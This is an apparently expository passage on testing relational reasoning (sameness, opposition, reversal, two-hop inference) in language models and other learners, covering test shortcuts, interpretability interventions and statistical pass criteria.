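The same–different block also allows the shortcut of answering "different" whenever a premise in the chain contains that word. The equivalent rule for opposition fails whenever the chain contains two or four opposites. If we leave irrelevant premises aside, this rule would score 100% with one premise, 75% with two, 53% with five and 57% over the whole block. The Llama models scored close to that, at 55% and 61%. But they also made many errors on the same–different problems, where the rule works, so it can't fully explain their results. Sorting their answers by the number of opposites in each problem would show how far they relied on it. The GPT-OSS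 models scored far too high to have used it.

### Irrelevant premises and shuffled order

A model could also apply the parity rule by counting every "opposite" in the prompt, without working out which items are linked. Raemaekers and colleagues repeated the whole battery with the premises in random order, but the count is the same in any order. Adding an irrelevant premise that contains "opposite" changes the count without changing the correct answer.

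Irrelevant premises made little difference to the GPT-OSS models on sameness and opposition, which is evidence that they weren't just counting. The Llama models did worse with an irrelevant premise, and worse still when the suggested conclusion was false, which points to a bias towards "yes". The GPT-OSS models leaned towards "no" and were 10 to 15 points more accurate on false conclusions.

In the shuffled version, GPT-OSS 120B dropped from 93.6% to 88.8% on the same–opposite block, and GPT-OSS 20B from 91.1% to 89.5%. Counting works equally well in any order, so the larger model's drop is another small sign that it was following the chain.

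Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, found that language models tended to fall back on random guessing in two-step inferences when the prompt included irrelevant premises. They then trained a three-layer transformer on such problems. It also guessed at first, but its accuracy later jumped to 100%, so even a very small transformer can learn to ignore irrelevant premises.

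### Transformation of function in words

In one of the problems on transformation of function, AGU means "yes", AGU has the same meaning as BUR, and BUR has the opposite meaning to LOP. The task is to determine whether LOP has the same meaning as "yes". The GPT-OSS models were nearly perfect on such problems. The Llama models made errors only on those with sameness, difference or opposition, and made more errors as premises were added.

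This is a weak test of transformation of function because a model can treat "yes" as one more item in the chain without using its meaning. Raemaekers and colleagues suggest a better test for future work. They would instruct the model to respond "yes" to GUK, state that GUK is opposite to TOK, and then present TOK. A model that answers "no" has produced a response that the prompt never paired with any item.

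The nonwords don't make the problems entirely new either. A peer reviewer told Raemaekers and colleagues that nonwords reduce word-for-word overlap with the training data but don't remove "structural leakage", since a model may have learned from many puzzles of the same form. The researchers accepted this and also withdrew a claim that the models matched or beat people, because no one had given people this battery. Adults had scored between 80% and 90% on most parts of a different, 69-item test.

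A model that scores well on chains of premises may not do as well on other kinds of relational problems. *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026) distinguishes the number of items in a problem from the number that a model must consider together. A model can work through a long chain of sames and opposites one link at a time, so it has to consider only a few items together. On number puzzles, the performance of Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT 5.2 fell by 45% when the number of items to consider together rose from three to nine. Giving the models more computing time for reasoning didn't remove the problem.

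### Matching a relation to a relation

Relational match-to-sample takes more steps than a same-different task, because the learner must judge the sample pair, judge at least one of the options, and compare the two results. The extra steps alone make it harder. Suppose a learner judges each pair correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, and one option is a matching pair and the other is not. If it judges the sample and one option, it chooses correctly when both judgements are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

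The learner also needs to represent sameness in a form it can compare across pairs. A pigeon that pecks one button for "same" is responding to sameness, but that response doesn't let it pick which of two new pairs goes with the first pair.

*Language Models Do Not Possess the Uniquely Human Cognitive Ability*, posted in January 2024, reported that all six language models it tested failed this task. The models were GPT-4 and five small open models, including Llama 2 and Mistral. A sample such as FJ came with two options, such as AB and CC, and the correct choice was AB because its two letters differ, as they do in FJ. The models received instructions, worked examples and feedback after each choice, but did poorly over 25 trials. When the researchers explained the rule, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 repeated it accurately and still chose wrongly.

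Even at the time, the result was narrower than the paper's title. Language models process text in chunks called tokens, and a pair such as QQ may be a single token, which makes its two letters harder to compare. To address this, the researchers repeated the test with pairs of words, but only on two of the small models, which scored at chance. They did not ask the models to reason in writing, but suggested it as a next step.

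### Objects against relations in 2026

By October 2026 the strongest models were passing a visual version of the task. Minegishi and colleagues had models choose between an image that kept the pattern of two examples and one that reused their objects. The patterns combined colour and size, such as "small, large, small", and gave 25 relations. The researchers built 729 trials from these relations and presented each trial in both orders.

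Two small InternVL3 models, with 1 and 2 billion parameters, chose the pattern about half the time, which is the rate expected by chance, and so had no consistent preference. The 8-billion-parameter version chose it 29% of the time, so it usually chose the familiar objects, and the 38-billion-parameter version chose the pattern every time. The number of objects in each image also mattered. GPT-5.4-mini chose the pattern in about 23% of trials with three objects per image and 67% with twenty.

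Minegishi and colleagues found a possible shortcut in their design. The image that kept the pattern contained only one shape, as both examples did, while the other image mixed shapes, so a model could choose correctly without recognizing the pattern. When they rebuilt the other image with a single shape, the results for six models changed by no more than two percentage points. Five of those models were already at or near 100%, so this is little evidence about the weaker ones.

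A model could still score 100% with another shortcut, always choosing the less familiar image, because only the image that kept the pattern had unfamiliar objects. The same shortcut would have worked perfectly in a further task, where the examples shared only the number of objects. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93% on that task and GPT-5.4 did worse, so they can't have been using the shortcut consistently. A direct check would offer two images of entirely new objects, only one of which keeps the pattern.

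The researchers also examined the models layer by layer. Each layer represents an image as a vector, and they measured whether the vectors for the examples were closer to the vector for the image with the same objects or the one with the same pattern. In two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, they were closer to the image with the same objects in the early layers and to the one with the same pattern in the later layers. The switch occurred about 45% of the way through the smaller model and 30% of the way through the larger.

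In the smallest Qwen3.5 model, every layer grouped images mainly by their objects. Yet the model chose at chance and did not favour the familiar objects, so the way a layer groups images doesn't determine its choice. An experiment on Gemma-4-26B gave better evidence. When the researchers switched off three attention heads, which carry information between parts of the input, the accuracy of the model's direct answers fell from 100% to chance.

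### Reversing a fact learned in training

All these tests gave the relation in the prompt. Results differ for relations learned in training. A model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B, which amounts to failing a test of mutual entailment. Berglund and colleagues named this failure the reversal curse in 2023.

A reversal test is fair only if the reversed statement follows from the original. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping A and B doesn't always give a valid inverse. The swap is valid for sameness and opposition because each relation is its own inverse.

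Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash facts about invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time", either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. With the whole dataset in the prompt, the model almost always chose the right name for a description from four options. After fine-tuning on statements that began with the name, it was almost always wrong, whereas guessing would have scored 25%. It did worse than guessing because it always chose names that it had been trained to produce.

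The gap was smaller with statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the nonwords may have interfered with reasoning over a long prompt. The question was also easier in one respect, since it named both items and the model only had to choose whether glon were "less" or "more" dangerous than femp, without recalling one item from the other.

The curse persisted in 2026 under standard training, in which a model learns to predict the next token. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, measured reversal accuracy near 0%, even though they had included many other facts in both directions to teach the model that the relations could be reversed. Hiding parts of the training sentences and having the model fill them in raised accuracy on the celebrity facts to 45% for Gemma-3 4B and 86% for BERT-Large. When they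 never hid the first name, so that the model never practised predicting A from B, accuracy went back to 0%.

Even the models that answer reversed questions correctly may not have learned that a statement and its reverse state the same fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that the model's internal representations of the two directions stayed far apart, as if it had stored two separate facts. They tested only for linear links between the representations, so a more complicated link is possible. Still, a correct reversed answer doesn't prove that the model derived it from the original statement.

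A failure doesn't prove that the model lacks the relation, either. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on invented families. After learning that A is the father of B, the models could answer "Who is the son of A?", which requires knowing how "father" and "son" are related. They scored above 95% on such questions under the best training conditions, but did much worse when the question named B and the answer was A. The gap was just as large for relations such as "friend", which don't change when reversed, so the difficulty came from the order of the names.

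Opposition is awkward to test. If a model has learned "A is opposite to B", it can answer "What is opposite to A?" by recalling which item came after A, without reversing the statement. "What is opposite to B?" does require reversal, but a model may fail it because it can't retrieve A. A better test gives both items, as in "Is B opposite to A?", and includes as many false statements as true ones.

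Several methods reduce the curse. Lampinen and colleagues had a model write out reversals and other inferences from the training facts, then added these to the training data. This raised accuracy on the celebrities almost to the level the model reached when the facts were in the prompt. Zhu and colleagues presented facts about people's jobs in both orders during training, and the gap nearly vanished. These experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash and smaller models, so they don't show how much of the curse remains in the frontier models of late 2026.

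### Combining two facts

Combinatorial entailment also depends on where the facts appeared in training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small transformer on single facts and on two-step examples, each combining two of those facts. They kept some of the single facts out of every two-step example. The model learned those facts individually, but it could combine two facts only if the second had already been the second step of another training example. Otherwise its accuracy stayed near chance however long they trained it.

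They trace the failure to what the different layers learn. The lower layers find the middle item. With single facts, that item is already the answer, so the upper layers learn only to output it and not to look up a second fact. Passing the result through the same layers again largely solved the problem. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) describes a stricter limit, in which models succeeded only if the training examples had included each fact in the position it held in the two-step question.

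Suppose an experimenter fine-tunes a model on the A1 network one link at a time. The model has learned that B1 is the same as A1 and that A1 is opposite to C2, but it has never used either fact in a two-step answer. Given Zhang and colleagues' results, we should expect it to fail a test of the relation between B1 and C2, even if it has learned how sameness and opposition combine.

Models do much better when the prompt states both relations. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, gave eleven open models two facts about three entities and asked about a relation that followed from them. The relations included equivalence and "signed" interactions, such as those in biological networks. Models with more than about ten billion parameters usually answered correctly, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names. Qin and colleagues also altered the models'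 internal states to find out how they represented the relations.

Prompts with few items can reveal the answer. Zhu and colleagues tested their models on new names with prompts of the form "A is the father of B. B is the son of", and accuracy became nearly perfect after enough training. But A is the only other name in the prompt, so a model could copy it. They acknowledge that shallow matching might solve some of their questions. Adding other families to the prompt would remove this shortcut.

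### What written-out reasoning changes

A model that fails when it answers directly may pass when it reasons in writing, because facts it learned separately in training then appear together in the text it is processing. If it writes "B1 is the same as A1, and A1 is opposite to C2" before it answers, both facts are available to it, much as if the tester had put them in the prompt.

A model may need to learn how to lay out the steps of its reasoning. *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (2025) found that transformers seldom connected separately learned facts into a complete chain without examples. They improved sharply when the prompt contained a few worked chains, which helped by showing the order of the steps.

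Models can still fail on longer chains. In *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (2025), a model that had learned to write out two-step chains could not directly handle three steps. It succeeded when the researchers split the problem into two overlapping two-step problems, and it scored above 90% after they added three-step examples to its training data. A test of the parity rule should therefore include chains longer than any in the worked examples.

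Written reasoning can also rely on different mechanisms in the model than a direct answer does. After Minegishi and colleagues switched off the three attention heads in Gemma-4-26B, its direct answers were at chance, but with step-by-step reasoning it again chose the pattern every time. A tester should therefore report direct and reasoned answers separately, and must run the same model both ways to measure the effect of reasoning. The gap between the Llama and GPT-OSS models in the large battery doesn't isolate this effect, because the models also differ in their design and training.

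The written steps may show whether the model combined relations or ruled out an alternative, but a model can write a sound derivation and still reach its answer in another way. To check this, a tester can change a single "opposite" to "same" in the written steps and let the model continue. If the model relies on those steps, its final answer should reverse, by the parity rule. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have used the altered step, or it may have detected that the step conflicted with the prompt. Having the model continue without the original facts would help to separate these explanations.

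## Looking for the relation inside the model

A model can answer every question about sameness correctly without showing how it reached its answers. Suppose two programs judge whether two pairs of shapes show the same relation. One labels each pair "same" or "different", discards the shapes and compares the two labels. The other keeps all four shapes until the last step and computes the answer from them directly. Their answers agree on every possible trial, so no behavioural test can tell them apart. Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) make this point about vision networks in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, and add that pretrained models are even harder to interpret because researchers often don't know what was in the training data.

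Researchers can change a neural network's intermediate values and see how its answer changes. If the network has learned an abstract relation, it should represent that relation in a form separable from the items being related, so swapping its internal representations of the items should leave the relation intact.

### Exchanging the items in a language model

Qin and colleagues tested this prediction on the eleven open models to which they gave two facts about three entities. The models came from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families and had 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The 14 settings fell into four groups: family trees, orderings such as age or compass direction, signed interactions and equivalence. In the signed settings, one gene activates or represses another, or one neuron excites or inhibits another. In the equivalence settings, variables are equal or not equal, and propositions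 are equivalent or incompatible. The prompts contained no worked examples.

A transformer represents each word of a prompt as a vector, which it updates layer by layer. Qin and colleagues recorded these vectors for a control prompt, "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol", and for a donor prompt with the same structure, "Daisy has daughter Eve. Eve has daughter Fiona". They replaced the vectors for the first "Beth" in the control recording with those for the first "Eve" in the donor recording. They then held the result, which they call a mosaic, fixed while the model answered questions about it.

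The experiment distinguishes between two hypotheses about what Eve's vectors contain. If the model uses attribute tagging, it attaches the fact "has mother Daisy" to Eve, and that fact moves with her vectors into the mosaic. If the model uses identity–structure binding, the vectors combine Eve's name with a marker for her place in the family. In the control prompt, the person in that place is Alice's daughter, so the model should then treat Alice as Eve's mother.

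The models answered as if Eve had taken Beth's place in the whole family. They treated Alice, not Daisy, as Eve's mother, and Carol as Eve's daughter, although neither prompt mentioned Eve and Carol together. They still treated Carol as Alice's granddaughter. Qin and colleagues found similar results in every setting, including equality, and in every model that could do the underlying task. Stored word order can't explain this, because swapping the position information attached to two names hardly changed the answers.

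This is good evidence that the models separate an item from its place in a structure. But the words "has daughter" stayed in the mosaic throughout, so the experiment does not show where the relation's meaning comes from.

### Identity plus role

Qin and colleagues then asked how a model combines a name with its role. The simplest possibility is addition:

a(n, s) ≈ φ_name(n) + φ_role(s)

Here a(n, s) is the vector for name n in role s, φ_name(n) depends only on the name, and φ_role(s) depends only on the role. If this is right, moving any name from role s₁ to role s₂ should change its vector by the same amount:

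δ = a(n, s₂) − a(n, s₁) ≈ φ_role(s₂) − φ_role(s₁)

They measured δ by placing one name, such as Daisy, first in one prompt and last in another. They then added δ to Alice's vectors in a third prompt and subtracted it from Carol's. The models answered as if Alice and Carol had swapped roles, even though δ came from a different name. The intervention worked in most settings, with exceptions among the orderings, such as east–west.

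The exchange Qin and colleagues ran can't test the formula for equality, because if x equals y and y equals z, swapping x and z changes nothing. A prompt with one equality and one inequality would work. If x equals y but y does not equal z, the swap should make y equal to z and no longer equal to x.

### Do two negative links make a positive one?

Under the parity rule, if gene A represses B and B represses C, for example, then A should activate C. Only the signed settings could test this rule, because "not equal" and "incompatible" in the equivalence settings work like difference, not opposition.

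The prompt templates allowed two negative links, but Qin and colleagues don't report results for them separately. Their accuracy figures cover a selection of two-step questions, and their detailed examples have either two positive links or a negative link followed by a positive one. Some of the gene results were also hard to interpret because the model did poorly on the task. The study therefore doesn't establish that these models follow the parity rule. Scoring the prompts with two negative links separately would show whether they do.

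Another mosaic suggests how a model might apply the rule. The model could give each item a sign as it reads, or store the sign of each link and combine the signs only when asked. In the control prompt, A activates B and B activates C. In the donor prompt, A represses B and B activates C. Qin and colleagues replaced the control vectors from the second relation phrase through C with the donor's. The answer should be that A represses C if C's vectors held a running total of the signs, and that A activates C if they held only the sign of the latest link.

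Across the settings, the answers mostly fitted the second account, although some answers about family trees followed the running total. If models treat chains of opposites the same way, each extra premise adds work when the model answers. That would fit the Llama models' poor scores on long same–opposite chains, but nobody has tested the connection.

Qin and colleagues also edited a small set of the model's stored entries that lead from Alice's role to her name. The model still named Beth as Alice's daughter, but it now named Daisy as Beth's mother. When they edited the entries leading from name to role and asked yes/no questions, the answers changed in both directions. The contrast supports testing mutual entailment with questions that name both items.

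### Swapping an equality inside a small network

The mosaics show that items and roles are separable, but not whether a network computes "same" as a value of its own. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, looked for such a value in a small network trained on random vectors. The network received four items, w, x, y and z, and had to compute

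(w = x) = (y = z)

The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The trained network was accurate on vectors it had never received, but it could have worked like either of the two programs described at the start of this section.

Geiger and colleagues ran the network on a base input, such as (A, A, B, B), and a source input, such as (C, D, E, E). They then copied part of the network's internal state from the source run into the base run. If that part records whether the first pair is the same or different, the base run now has "different" for the first pair and "same" for the second, so its answer should change from "true" to "false". The share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer is the interchange intervention accuracy. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses the same task to explain the underlying idea that a network and an algorithm match if they respond alike to corresponding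 changes.

A single neuron may contribute to several values, so Geiger and colleagues looked for the verdict in combinations of neurons. Their method, distributed alignment search, rotates the list of neuron activations so that each new number is a mixture of the old ones, swaps some of the new numbers, and then reverses the rotation. Training adjusts only the rotation, not the network. The table shows the accuracy for a network with 16 neurons per layer when the search used eight numbers for each value. Chance is 0.50.

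| Value the network might hold | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| First equality only | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first item | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The perfect score in layer 1 supports the program that judges each pair before comparing the verdicts. The best alignment with groups of individual neurons reached only 0.73, so the verdicts were spread across neurons. These scores are the best of three searches and come from the swaps used to train the rotation, so they don't show how well the rotation would work on new swaps.

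A successful swap could still have transferred the identities of the two items instead of whether they were equal. Geiger and colleagues therefore searched the numbers that carried the first equality for a part that carried the identity of the first item. They did not find one, and the accuracy was 0.51. They repeated the procedure on BERT, fine-tuned to classify whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word. Swapping the numbers that carried whether one word implied the other again worked perfectly. But those numbers could be split into parts that carried the identities of the two words, with accuracy of up to 0.98.

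BERT had therefore stored two words side by side, in a form that looked like a relation until the researchers examined its parts. Both networks solved their tasks and passed the first swap test, so it took this second search to distinguish a stored relation from a stored pair.

### Objects first, then the comparison

Lepori and colleagues studied larger networks, the pretrained vision transformers that do well on same-different tasks. They fine-tuned these models on 6,400 images of simple objects, with each object having one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours. In one task, the network judged whether two objects were the same. In the other, a version of relational match-to-sample, it judged whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation. Transformers pretrained with CLIP or with DINOv2, which uses images without captions, scored at least 97% on both tasks.

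In the CLIP transformer, the early layers mostly passed information between parts of one object, and layers around the middle of the network began to pass it between the two objects. In the relational task, exchange between the two pairs peaked later still. Minegishi and colleagues found a similar progression from objects to relations in vision-language models. Attention patterns only suggest a sequence of steps, so Lepori and colleagues also intervened on the model.

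They used distributed alignment search to copy one object's colour or shape into another. If two objects differed only in colour, copying the right colour should change the model's answer from "different" to "same". This worked in the early layers, and changing the colour left the shape intact. From layer 5 on, changing the object's vectors no longer had the intended effect.

They then replaced the colours or shapes of both objects with vectors that no training image had produced. The network should answer "same" if the two new vectors were identical and "different" otherwise. It generalised well to sums of familiar vectors and less well to blends of them. It had little success with vectors whose individual numbers came from the familiar range, and none with entirely random ones. The comparison works without a list of known objects, but only on inputs fairly close to familiar ones. The abstraction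 is therefore more limited than a relation that holds whichever items are swapped in.

Lepori and colleagues found further evidence that the stages matter by training networks from scratch. They added one training goal that rewarded separate representations of shape and colour, and another that rewarded attention within objects before attention between them. The table gives percentage accuracy on test images and on new combinations of shape and colour.

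| Added goal | Same-different: test | Same-different: new combinations | Relational task: test | Relational task: new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 76.0 | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| Separate shape and colour | 94.6 | 86.1 | 54.4 | 54.1 |
| Staged attention | 93.9 | 92.3 | 50.1 | 50.1 |
| Both | – | – | 94.1 | 77.4 |

Either goal was enough for the simpler task, but the relational task needed both. A network can therefore fail a relational test because it represents the objects badly, doesn't compare them properly, or both.

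### Information a model holds but does not use

The usual way to look for a relation inside a model is to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the relation from the model's internal values. Diera and Scherp used one to recognise antonyms in Llama. A probe can show that the information can be decoded, but not that the model uses it, because the information could be present without affecting what the model does.

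Lepori and colleagues compared the two directly in the relational task. They trained a probe at each layer to classify pairs as "same" or "different". Probe accuracy reached a ceiling at about layer 5 and stayed there in later layers. The probes also gave them a direction in the model's internal space for each label. They added the "different" direction to the vectors of a matching pair, which should have made the model process the pair as if it didn't match.

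Intervening on the verdict at layer 5 reliably changed the model's answer. In later layers the same intervention mostly failed, although the probe could still read the verdict almost perfectly. As a control, the "same" direction was added to pairs that already matched, which had little effect at any layer. The model therefore used the verdict at layer 5, but the copies in the objects' later vectors no longer determined its answer. The model may have moved the information elsewhere, since from about layer 6 the objects' vectors drew mainly on background parts of the image. A failed intervention shows only that the model doesn't depend on that information in that place and form.

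Qin and colleagues based their main conclusions on the model's own answers after they changed the vectors, rather than on probes. They therefore detected only information that the model could use. However, the method works only with models that can already do the task.

### Can a flexible search find anything?

Distributed alignment search trains a rotation until the swaps succeed, so a flexible enough search might succeed with any network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that a search allowed to use any reversible transformation, not just rotations, can match any network to any algorithm for the task under fairly weak assumptions. One assumption is that each layer preserves all the information about the input. An unrestricted transformation can then recover the whole input, compute the algorithm's answer and pick internal values that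 produce it. The swaps can therefore succeed even when the transformation, rather than the network, carries out the algorithm.

They demonstrated the problem on the same equality task. With a flexible transformation, the swaps were almost perfectly accurate in all three layers of a trained network, so the drop after layer 1 disappeared. In untrained networks with random weights, their accuracy still exceeded 80%.

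One reply is to allow only rotations or other linear transformations, as Geiger and colleagues did. Their searches found nothing in small random networks, and began to succeed only when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. In a language model that Sutter and colleagues tracked through training, the success of linear transformations rose roughly in step with the model's skill, while flexible ones succeeded from the start. But this restriction is justified only if networks store the relevant values linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known example of a non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model, though it cites small recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly.

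Another reply is to test the transformation on new items. Sutter and colleagues trained one on sentences containing some names, and it failed on sentences containing other names. Testing on separate items can therefore catch a transformation that has only memorised its training examples, just as it can catch a learner that has done the same.

Neither reply fully answers a newer objection. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a thought experiment that adds a neuron to a language model to register whether a sentence is about a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. A separate direction in the model controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". A linear transformation can combine the two, so that swapping the combined value makes the subject's gender appear to determine the verb. The researchers found such "parasite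 features" in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear transformations slightly more flexible than rotations. Testing on new items might not expose a parasite, because the unused direction can sort those items correctly too.

Earlier critics had raised a related problem, and defenders replied that an intervention isn't misleading just because it uses parts of the model's state that normally have no effect. That is fair, but a tester who wants to know whether a model uses a relation still has to check that the search didn't create the link it found.

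This objection applies more to some studies than to others. Qin and colleagues trained no transformation for the mosaics or the role exchange. They only moved, added and subtracted vectors that the model had produced. Lepori and colleagues flipped a verdict using a direction trained to read the relation, not to change the answer. Their intervention failed in later layers, so the method doesn't succeed everywhere. The equality result of Geiger and colleagues depends most on the search, though the small size of their network and the checks on random networks count in its favour.

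A tester can also run the search on a relation that the model has no reason to use. Suppose a model has learned to match shades under SAME and OPPOSITE cues, and the sample's shape never matters. The tester could search for a value that makes round samples count as SAME trials and square ones as OPPOSITE trials. If those swaps succeed as often as swaps of the real cue, a high score for the real cue is not evidence that the model uses it.

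## What score counts as a pass

Most testers can't look inside a learner and have to judge it by its answers, so they need a pass mark. A single overall percentage is a poor choice because a learner can get most answers right with a wrong rule. Suppose a learner answers "opposite" whenever any link in a chain is an opposite. If a tester asks how each B item in the A1 network relates to each C item, the learner gets three of the four relations right.

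| Relation | Opposites in the chain | Correct answer | Learner's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 to C1 | 0 | Same | Same |
| B1 to C2 | 1 | Opposite | Opposite |
| B2 to C1 | 1 | Opposite | Opposite |
| B2 to C2 | 2 | Same | Opposite |

The learner scores 75% and passes at a threshold of 70%, even though it can't combine two opposites. It also averages 75% in a matching task with C1 and C2 as the comparisons, but its errors are distributed differently. When B2 is the sample, it treats both comparisons as opposites of B2, so it guesses under OPPOSITE, where both seem right, and under SAME, where neither does. If each guess is independent, it has a 64% chance of getting at least 12 of 16 trials right.

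A higher overall threshold would fail this learner on this test, but not on every test. If only a tenth of the questions contained two opposites and the rest contained one or none, the same learner would score 90%.

### A criterion for each kind of trial

Each kind of trial should have its own pass criterion, and chains with two or more opposites should be scored separately. In longer chains, comparing scores by the number of opposites also helps distinguish a learner that uses the parity rule (an even number of opposites gives sameness, an odd number gives opposition) from one that uses another rule.

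| Opposites in the chain | Correct answer | "Opposite if there are any" | "Same if there are two or more" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Same | Right | Wrong if it answers "opposite" to everything else |
| 1 | Opposite | Right | Right |
| 2 | Same | Wrong | Right |
| 3 | Opposite | Right | Wrong |
| 4 | Same | Wrong | Right |

A learner that follows the last rule and answers "same" when there are no opposites will pass every test with two-link chains. It first fails on a chain with three opposites, so a test of the parity rule needs to include such chains.

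Setting a separate criterion for each kind of trial also makes good learners more likely to fail. Suppose there are four kinds of trial with eight trials each, and a pass requires at least seven correct of every kind. A learner that guesses on one kind has a 3.5% chance of passing that kind. But a learner that knows the relations and slips on 5% of trials will fail the whole test about one time in five. A single failure is therefore a reason to test the learner again.

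### How many independent answers there are

A learner that guesses on 16 two-choice trials has a probability of about 0.002 of getting 14 or more correct. That figure assumes 16 independent guesses, and a learner may make far fewer.

*Arbitrarily Applicable Same/Opposite Relational Responding with NARS* (Johansson, Hammer and Lofthouse, 2025) reports a program's perfect score on a single stimulus network. Suppose a different learner assumes that each B item goes with a different C item, and that OPPOSITE always picks whichever item SAME doesn't. Its choice for B1 under SAME then determines its other three answers, so it will score 100% if it happens to choose C1 and 0% if it happens to choose C2, however many trials the tester runs.

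The chance of a perfect score by luck therefore depends on how many free choices the learner makes.

| How the learner guesses | Free choices per stimulus network | Chance of a perfect score on one | Networks needed for a chance below 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afresh on each of 16 trials | 16 | 1 in 65,536 | 1 |
| Once for each question | 4 | 1 in 16 | 3 |
| Once for each sample, treating the cues as complements | 2 | 1 in 4 | 5 |
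| Once in all, also matching items one to one | 1 | 1 in 2 | 10 |

In *From operant learning to arbitrarily applicable relational responding*, a review of their work with NARS, Johansson and Hammer (2026) treat the program's score of 100%, against the 50% expected by chance, as confirmation that it wasn't guessing. But the program would have got the same score if it had made one lucky guess and stuck to it. The rules that NARS had stored are better evidence against luck than its score.

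Testing several people can provide evidence unavailable from a single stimulus network. In the experiment by Roche and colleagues, all seven students who passed the first test also passed a second one with new syllables. If each student had made a single arbitrary choice, the chance of all seven passing would have been 1 in 128.

The stimulus networks have to be independent too. If the tester always introduces B1 before B2 and C1 before C2, a learner that pairs items by order of appearance will be right every time. Randomising the order reduces that strategy to chance. Extra stimulus networks don't rule out a shortcut that works in all of them, such as pairing items because they were correct under the same cue.

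Ruling out luck also takes less evidence than showing that a learner is reliable. If it passes n stimulus networks without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When a learner passes on n stimulus networks in a row, the upper bound on its failure rate is the rate at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time. The bound is 95% for one network, 26% for ten and about 5% for sixty. With three failures in sixty, it rises to about 12%. These bounds apply only to stimulus networks of the kind tested, not to larger ones or other formats.

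### Margins of error for grouped trials

Learners often get some stimulus networks entirely right and others partly or entirely wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the uncertainty of an average score when questions come in related groups, or clusters:

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

SE₀ is the standard error for n unrelated questions, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same cluster. If answers within a cluster are unrelated, the sum is close to zero. If they always agree, each cluster counts as one observation.

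Suppose a learner takes 16 trials on each of ten stimulus networks and scores 80%, getting every trial right on eight networks and every trial wrong on the other two. Treating the 160 trials as independent gives a standard error of 3.2 points and a 95% interval from 74% to 86%. Miller's formula gives a standard error of 12.6 points, four times as large. The effect can be almost as large in ordinary benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error three times the usual one.

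Asking a language model the same question repeatedly gives a better estimate of how often it gets that question right, but doesn't increase the number of questions in the test. Miller recommends averaging the scores for each question before calculating the standard error.

The larger standard error in the example produces an interval from 55% to 105%, but a score can't exceed 100%. The usual method assumes many independent clusters, and ten are too few. It also fails at a perfect score, where it gives a standard error of zero however few stimulus networks were tested. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) tested several kinds of interval on simulated data in which each task had its own success rate, scattered around an overall rate. For small tests with clustered questions, it recommends a Bayesian model with the same structure. In a same/opposite test, this model would give each stimulus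 network its own success rate.

If several learners take the same test, the tester should compare them question by question, because some questions are harder for all of them. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) does this with a model that gives each cluster its own level of difficulty. The method assumes that answers are equally correlated within every cluster. Miller's formula works without that assumption, so comparing the two results is a useful check.

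### Pass criteria in use

The weakest common criterion is a score significantly above chance. On 16 two-choice trials, 12 correct is enough at the usual 5% level, so the learner that answers "opposite" whenever it can would pass. The criterion also gets easier to meet as the test gets longer, because a guesser's score varies less over more trials. With 60 trials, 62% is significant, and with 1,000 trials, 53% is. A score just above chance shows that something in the task influences the learner's answers, but it doesn't show what that something is.

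Studies of derived relations usually require mastery, often defined as 90% correct. *A family study of symbolic learning and synaptic plasticity* used 90% in testing and excluded one participant who fell short. Its training criterion was 95% in blocks of 15 trials, which allowed no errors, since 14 out of 15 is only 93%.

A learner can reach a mastery score while always getting one relation wrong. In *Equivalence Class Formation in Adults with Severe Behavioral Problems*, one of the mixed tests had 54 trials on 18 relations, and participants needed 50 correct answers to pass. If each relation came up three times, a participant could get one wrong every time and still pass. *Naming of Stimuli in Equivalence Class Formation in Children* gave each relation 30 trials and reported the results for each one separately, which makes such a failure visible.

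The study of adults used another criterion in training, 12 correct answers in a row. Someone guessing between two options would need 8,190 trials on average to do this. But the learner that gets three quarters of the relations right would need only about 122 if the trials came in random order, because it would pass as soon as the fourth relation didn't come up for 12 trials. A run of correct answers is therefore a poor criterion for a test unless the run must include every kind of trial.

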